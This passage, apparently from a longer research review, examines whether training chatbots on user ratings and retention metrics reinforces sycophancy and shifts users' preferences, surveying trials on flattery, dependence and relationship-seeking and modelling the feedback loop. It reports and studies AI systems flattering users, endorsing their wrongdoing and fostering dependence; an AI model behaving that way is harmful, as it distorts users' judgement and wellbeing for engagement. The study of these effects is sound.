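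Edits that stay in the code are better evidence than a quick thumbs-up because the programmer has had a chance to run them. But this measure would also rise if programmers trusted Composer so much that they stopped checking its work. Jackson and colleagues expect future feedback to arrive less often and cover whole tasks, which should make outcomes easier to judge. They also want to adapt Composer to particular organisations, which would give it more information about the people whose responses train it.

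### Return visits as a measure of success

A company can use return visits to judge its chatbot without including them in the training reward. Evaluation metrics and training rewards are easy to confuse because both often influence the same product.

| Product | What training or answer selection rewards | What the company uses to judge versions |
|---|---|---|
| Chai, 2023 | Predicted continuation, few requests for another answer, or stars | Conversation length and activity on day 30 |
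| Meta's AI characters | Annotators' rankings by engagement, with user signals helping to choose examples | Breadth and depth of use over seven days |
| ChatGPT, April 2025 | Several rewards, including thumbs ratings | Thumbs ratings and, by employees' account, daily return |
| Slingshot AI's Ash | Predictions of many behaviours, including return | Return visits |

Only Ash's reward includes a prediction of whether users will return. The other companies used return visits, or a similar measure, to choose between versions.

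Irvine and colleagues describe retention as the overall measure that commercial firms often aim to optimise. OpenAI's spokesperson presented return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. They can be, but a retention measure counts a job applicant as a loss if she stops coming back because her letter got her a job, and as a gain if she keeps coming back because she needs the chatbot's reassurance before every letter.

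Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that retention targets and usage-based pricing reinforce training on momentary approval. They add that companies train on plentiful, immediate signals because the outcomes people care about, such as less regret or progress towards a goal, arrive late and are hard to trace to particular answers. This argument about incentives is not a finding about any one product. Slingshot AI predicts return visits from each conversation. A company could predict regret or progress in the same way, but it would first have to ask users about them, whereas it records return visits automatically.

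## Studies of lasting change in users

A company can tell from its records whether people keep returning to a chatbot, but not whether the chatbot has changed what they want. The claim that sycophancy towards raters leads to changes in users' preferences depends on four steps, any of which could fail.

1. Training rewards a chatbot for pleasing its raters.
2. The chatbot carries the habit over to its users.
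3. Exposure to the habit changes what users believe, do or want.
4. The changed users give feedback that rewards more of the same.

Annotators' preference for agreement supports the first link, and the GPT-4o update supports the second. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that sycophancy is widespread. They gave 11 language models 2,000 Reddit posts about personal disputes in which other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases. The study did not compare training methods, so it does not show that human feedback caused the sycophancy. Testing the last two links requires studies of users.

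The fourth link turns the chain into a loop, and a simple model with invented numbers gives an idea of its strength. Let $p$ be how strongly users' feedback favours flattery, and $p_0$ its value before they meet the chatbot. Suppose that each retraining sets the amount of flattery to $ap$, and that exposure to it then moves users to $p_0 + b(ap)$. If $ab$ is between −1 and 1, repeated rounds bring $p$ to

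$$\frac{p_0}{1-ab}.$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, users' feedback ends up favouring flattery 25% more than it did at first. If users tire of flattery, $b$ is negative, and at $b = -0.2$ their feedback ends up favouring it 17% less. The effect grows without limit only if $ab$ reaches 1.

### After one conversation

In Cheng and colleagues' most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot endorsed what they had done and the other disapproved. People who talked to the endorsing version felt more in the right, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or make amends, by 0.49 points. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated themselves about 13% more likely to use it again. In two other experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read a single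 answer. The endorsing answer made them feel more in the right by 2.04 points in one experiment and 1.53 in the other.

Participants gave these answers right after reading or talking, so the results are immediate judgements and stated intentions. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to an intention to return, which is weaker evidence of dependence than a habit of returning.

Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that disapproved of what people had done, so some of the difference may come from being challenged rather than from being flattered. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, used a neutral comparison chatbot that presented several perspectives without taking sides. In a test with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other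 person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot. This suggests that Cheng and colleagues' figures may overstate the effect of flattery alone, although blaming someone else is different from feeling in the right.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports a related effect on beliefs. When an AI system chose information to suit a user's hypothesis, people became more confident in the hypothesis but got no closer to the truth. The paper warns of a feedback loop between a person's beliefs and the information they receive. This loop could operate even with a chatbot that never learns from anyone's ratings, so it belongs to the third link.

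Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 1,506 British adults talk once to a chatbot that either sought a relationship with them or avoided one. Among those who returned a month later, the two groups differed by 1.29 points out of 100 in how likely they were to seek AI companionship, a difference well within what chance could produce. If one warm conversation shifts that preference, the effect was too small or too brief for this study to detect.

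### Weeks of exposure

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults. They randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot, and asked those with a chatbot to hold 12 conversations about personal problems. The topics involved something unwise the user had done or was considering, such as neglecting sleep, so agreement could do some harm.

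The table compares the sycophantic version with the neutral one. The effect size $d$ is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect.

| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral | Size of $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for advice from friends and family over the chatbot | 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale | 0.19 |
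| Satisfaction with social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 | 0.20 |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference | 0.03 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference | 0.08 |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference | 0.01 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No significant difference | 0.06 |

The first row measures an inclination to use the chatbot, which is closer to a preference than a rating of one answer is. However, the difference appeared early in the trial, so it may reflect a quick judgement that this chatbot was understanding rather than a taste that formed slowly. The first survey asked about AI chatbots in general and the weekly surveys asked about the participant's own chatbot, so the trial cannot show how much each person changed. The comparison between groups is still fair because participants were randomly assigned.

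The second row is evidence that people's feelings about the rest of their lives changed, although they spent as much time with others as before. The last measurements came at the end of the three weeks, so it is not known whether either effect lasted after the exposure ended.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. The main outcomes included emotional dependence, meaning distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

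People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month more dependent on it, lonelier and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone who is becoming lonely for other reasons may talk to a chatbot more, so this result does not show that longer use caused the loneliness or the dependence.

For a given amount of use, people randomly assigned to the engaging or neutral voice were less dependent than those assigned to text. Personal conversations also led to slightly less dependence than freely chosen ones. However, people used the engaging voice for 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for text. If the voice increased dependence by keeping people talking, holding the amount of use constant would hide part of that effect.

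Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month, but every group used a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out causes such as holidays or the season. The trial provides little evidence about whether flattery changes people, because none of its nine conditions varied sycophancy. It also cannot show whether any dependence lasted, because the final measurements came in the fourth week of use.

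### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

Kirk and colleagues' main trial separated *liking*, the pleasure someone takes in an experience, from *wanting*, the drive to have it again. Most studies combine the two. They usually rise and fall together, but in addiction a person can want something more while enjoying it less.

The researchers controlled the chatbot with a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to the model's internal calculations at varying strengths. At positive strengths, the chatbot joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed personal interest in the user. At negative strengths, it was cold and formal. The steering also made the model more sycophantic on a standard benchmark, so the results are relevant to sycophancy but cannot separate its effects from those of warmth.

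The trial began with 2,028 British adults, who were to talk to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. All measures below use scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding | Change during the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Gap fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, not significant | Gap stayed about the same |
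| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell in both groups, faster with relationship-seeking |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose in both groups, faster with relationship-seeking |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 at the end | Adjusted for the answer before the trial |

The first three rows are judgements of the chatbot. The sadness measure is a proxy for wanting the chatbot, and it rose while enjoyment of the relationship-seeking versions fell. About 23% of participants individually showed this pattern of wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed the pattern.

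The sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and part of it may have been ordinary regret at the end of a daily routine. A behavioural test also gave less clear results than the surveys. When offered extra time at the end to say goodbye to their chatbot, 44% of participants took it, but the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups did not differ significantly overall.

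The last row of the table is the best evidence of a preference shift in these trials, because it concerns AI companionship in general rather than one answer, and the researchers measured it before and after. Participants who used relationship-seeking versions for the month also came to believe somewhat more strongly that AI systems are really conscious. However, the researchers took the final measurements at the last session. They followed up after a month without the chatbot only with people who had talked to it once, so nobody knows how long the effects of four weeks of use lasted.

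The split matters for the fourth link because different kinds of feedback would measure different parts of it. If a company trains on how engaging each conversation was, four weeks of exposure weaken the reward for relationship-seeking but do not eliminate it. If the company counts return visits, stronger wanting could increase the reward even as people enjoy the chatbot less. In the simple model above, $b$ would be negative for the first company and might be positive for the second.

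In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, by contrast, participants felt slightly more understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, and the increase was steeper for the sycophantic version. The chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations, so the change was in the users or in how they used it. Their mood after each conversation stayed flat or declined slightly, so a reward based on feeling understood would have grown with exposure, but one based on mood would not. The two trials used different models, topics and questions, so it is hard to tell why feeling understood rose in one and fell in the other.

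### Stated preferences over two years

Longer-term evidence shows little change in what people say they want. In 2023, participants in the PRISM-X study wrote a few sentences about how they wanted an AI model to behave. By 2025, the share using one daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. When Kirk and colleagues showed the 530 returning participants their old statements, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Of the preferences the researchers extracted from the statements, only the wish for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8%.

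The null result is fairly reassuring, but the test was weak. People tend to agree with what they have written, and the study had no comparison group of people who had avoided chatbots.

What people say they want may also stay the same when what they reward changes. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,396 of the original PRISM participants, who had stated their priorities and then rated answers in a median of six conversations. Their stated priorities did little to predict which concrete features, such as length, they rated highly. The job applicant could therefore keep saying that she wants honest criticism while she gives more and more of her thumbs-ups to praise.

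Chen and colleagues' study does not measure drift, because participants stated their priorities only once, before the conversations began. The researchers found stable differences between people in how much they valued features such as length, but consistency over a handful of conversations is not evidence of how months with a chatbot would affect users.

### Users who notice the flattery

Some users notice flattery and resent it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT in the second half of 2025. Some users recognised flattery by stock praise at the start of an answer, or by answers that changed with the wording of the question. Others tested for it by putting the same question to a rival chatbot, or by proposing a bad business idea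 to see whether ChatGPT would object. Many then told the chatbot to adopt a more critical persona.

Other users welcomed the agreement, especially people dealing with trauma, poor mental health or isolation. Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 9.5% of the discussion expressed serious concern about sycophancy and about 1.4% concerned addiction. They counted words in posts found by searching for terms related to sycophancy, so the figures don't measure how common either reaction is among users in general.

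Some experiments suggest that flattery can backfire. Noshin and colleagues cite experiments in which sycophancy reduced trust in a very friendly chatbot, because people found so much agreement insincere. Cheng and colleagues found a weaker effect, with sycophancy increasing moral trust less when the answer was warm and human-like than when its tone was neutral. But many of their participants did not recognise flattery, and called the sycophantic chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". Telling people that an answer came from an AI system rather than a person made them trust it less without reducing its effect on their judgement.

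Users who notice flattery could weaken the fourth link by giving it a thumbs-down. If they leave instead, a larger share of the ratings will come from people who like flattery, which is the change in the user base described earlier.

### Change that no feedback rewards

Chatbots can cause lasting change in users without any incentive to do so. In the three- and four-week trials, researchers fixed the chatbots' behaviour in advance, so the chatbots did not learn from participants. No chatbot received a higher reward when a participant came to want the chatbot more, so any changes the chatbots caused were side effects.

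The same could happen with a chatbot trained only on one-shot annotator ratings, as in the earlier example of warm answers that leave people less willing to hear criticism. But this training gives the chatbot no incentive to change users, because the reward does not depend on what they will want later.

In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues found that training on participants' ratings raised sycophancy by 0.50 points and relationship-seeking by 0.63 on ten-point scales. In their four-week trial, people found a moderate amount of relationship-seeking the most engaging, and the same amount produced the most attachment and the greatest demand for future AI companionship. A developer who chose the setting only for engagement would therefore have picked the one that made people most attached, without rewarding attachment.

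The two cases differ in what would happen if training stopped receiving feedback from anyone the chatbot had changed. A behaviour learned because it changed people would lose its reward, but one that changed them only as a side effect would continue, because its reward came from somewhere else.

Removing incentives to manipulate users doesn't prevent changes in users that are side effects, so developers would have to follow users over time to find them. Anderson and colleagues similarly write that single-session tests tend to miss harms such as entrenched beliefs, reduced confidence in one's own abilities and gradual over-reliance.

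A side effect can also become an incentive later, if the company retrains on ratings from users whose tastes the first version changed.

### A test of the fourth link

None of these studies trained a chatbot on feedback from users whom an earlier version had changed. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots and choose one to continue with, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. But these people had not taken part in the three-week trial, so their choices reflect preferences they already had. Offering the trial's participants the same choice before and after the three weeks would have been a first step toward testing whether chatbot use changes those preferences.

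A full test could extend the experiment suggested earlier for thumbs ratings.

1. Researchers assign new users at random to a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot for eight weeks.
2. Before and after, every user compares the same pairs of answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them.
3. All users then spend a month with the neutral chatbot and compare the answers again.
4. The researchers train a separate reward model on each group's comparisons from each stage, and use each one to train a copy of the same chatbot.

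If the fourth link holds, the sycophantic group's later comparisons will produce a more sycophantic copy than the neutral group's, while the two groups' initial comparisons will produce similar copies. The third step would show whether the change in users lasts.

The study would need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $d$ at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

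$$\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people. That is 392 for an effect of 0.2, about the size Ibrahim and colleagues found, and 1,568 if half of it has faded by the later measurement. Researchers should also ask people who drop out to complete the later comparisons, since those who dislike flattery may be the first to go. And they should pool each group's comparisons, because Chen and colleagues found that a median of six conversations was too few to estimate one person's tastes well.

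The retraining in the fourth step matters because it can amplify a small change in taste. Suppose users' votes are at first split evenly between flattering and candid answers, and eight weeks of flattery raise the flattering share to 55%. By the Bradley-Terry formula, flattering answers gain a reward advantage of 0.20. If the original model flatters people 30% of the time, retraining raises this to 39% with $\beta = 0.5$ and to 76% with $\beta = 0.1$, by the training formula given earlier.

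Even a temporary change in users' taste can contribute to the feedback loop. It only has to last until the company next collects feedback, which at Cursor can be a matter of hours.
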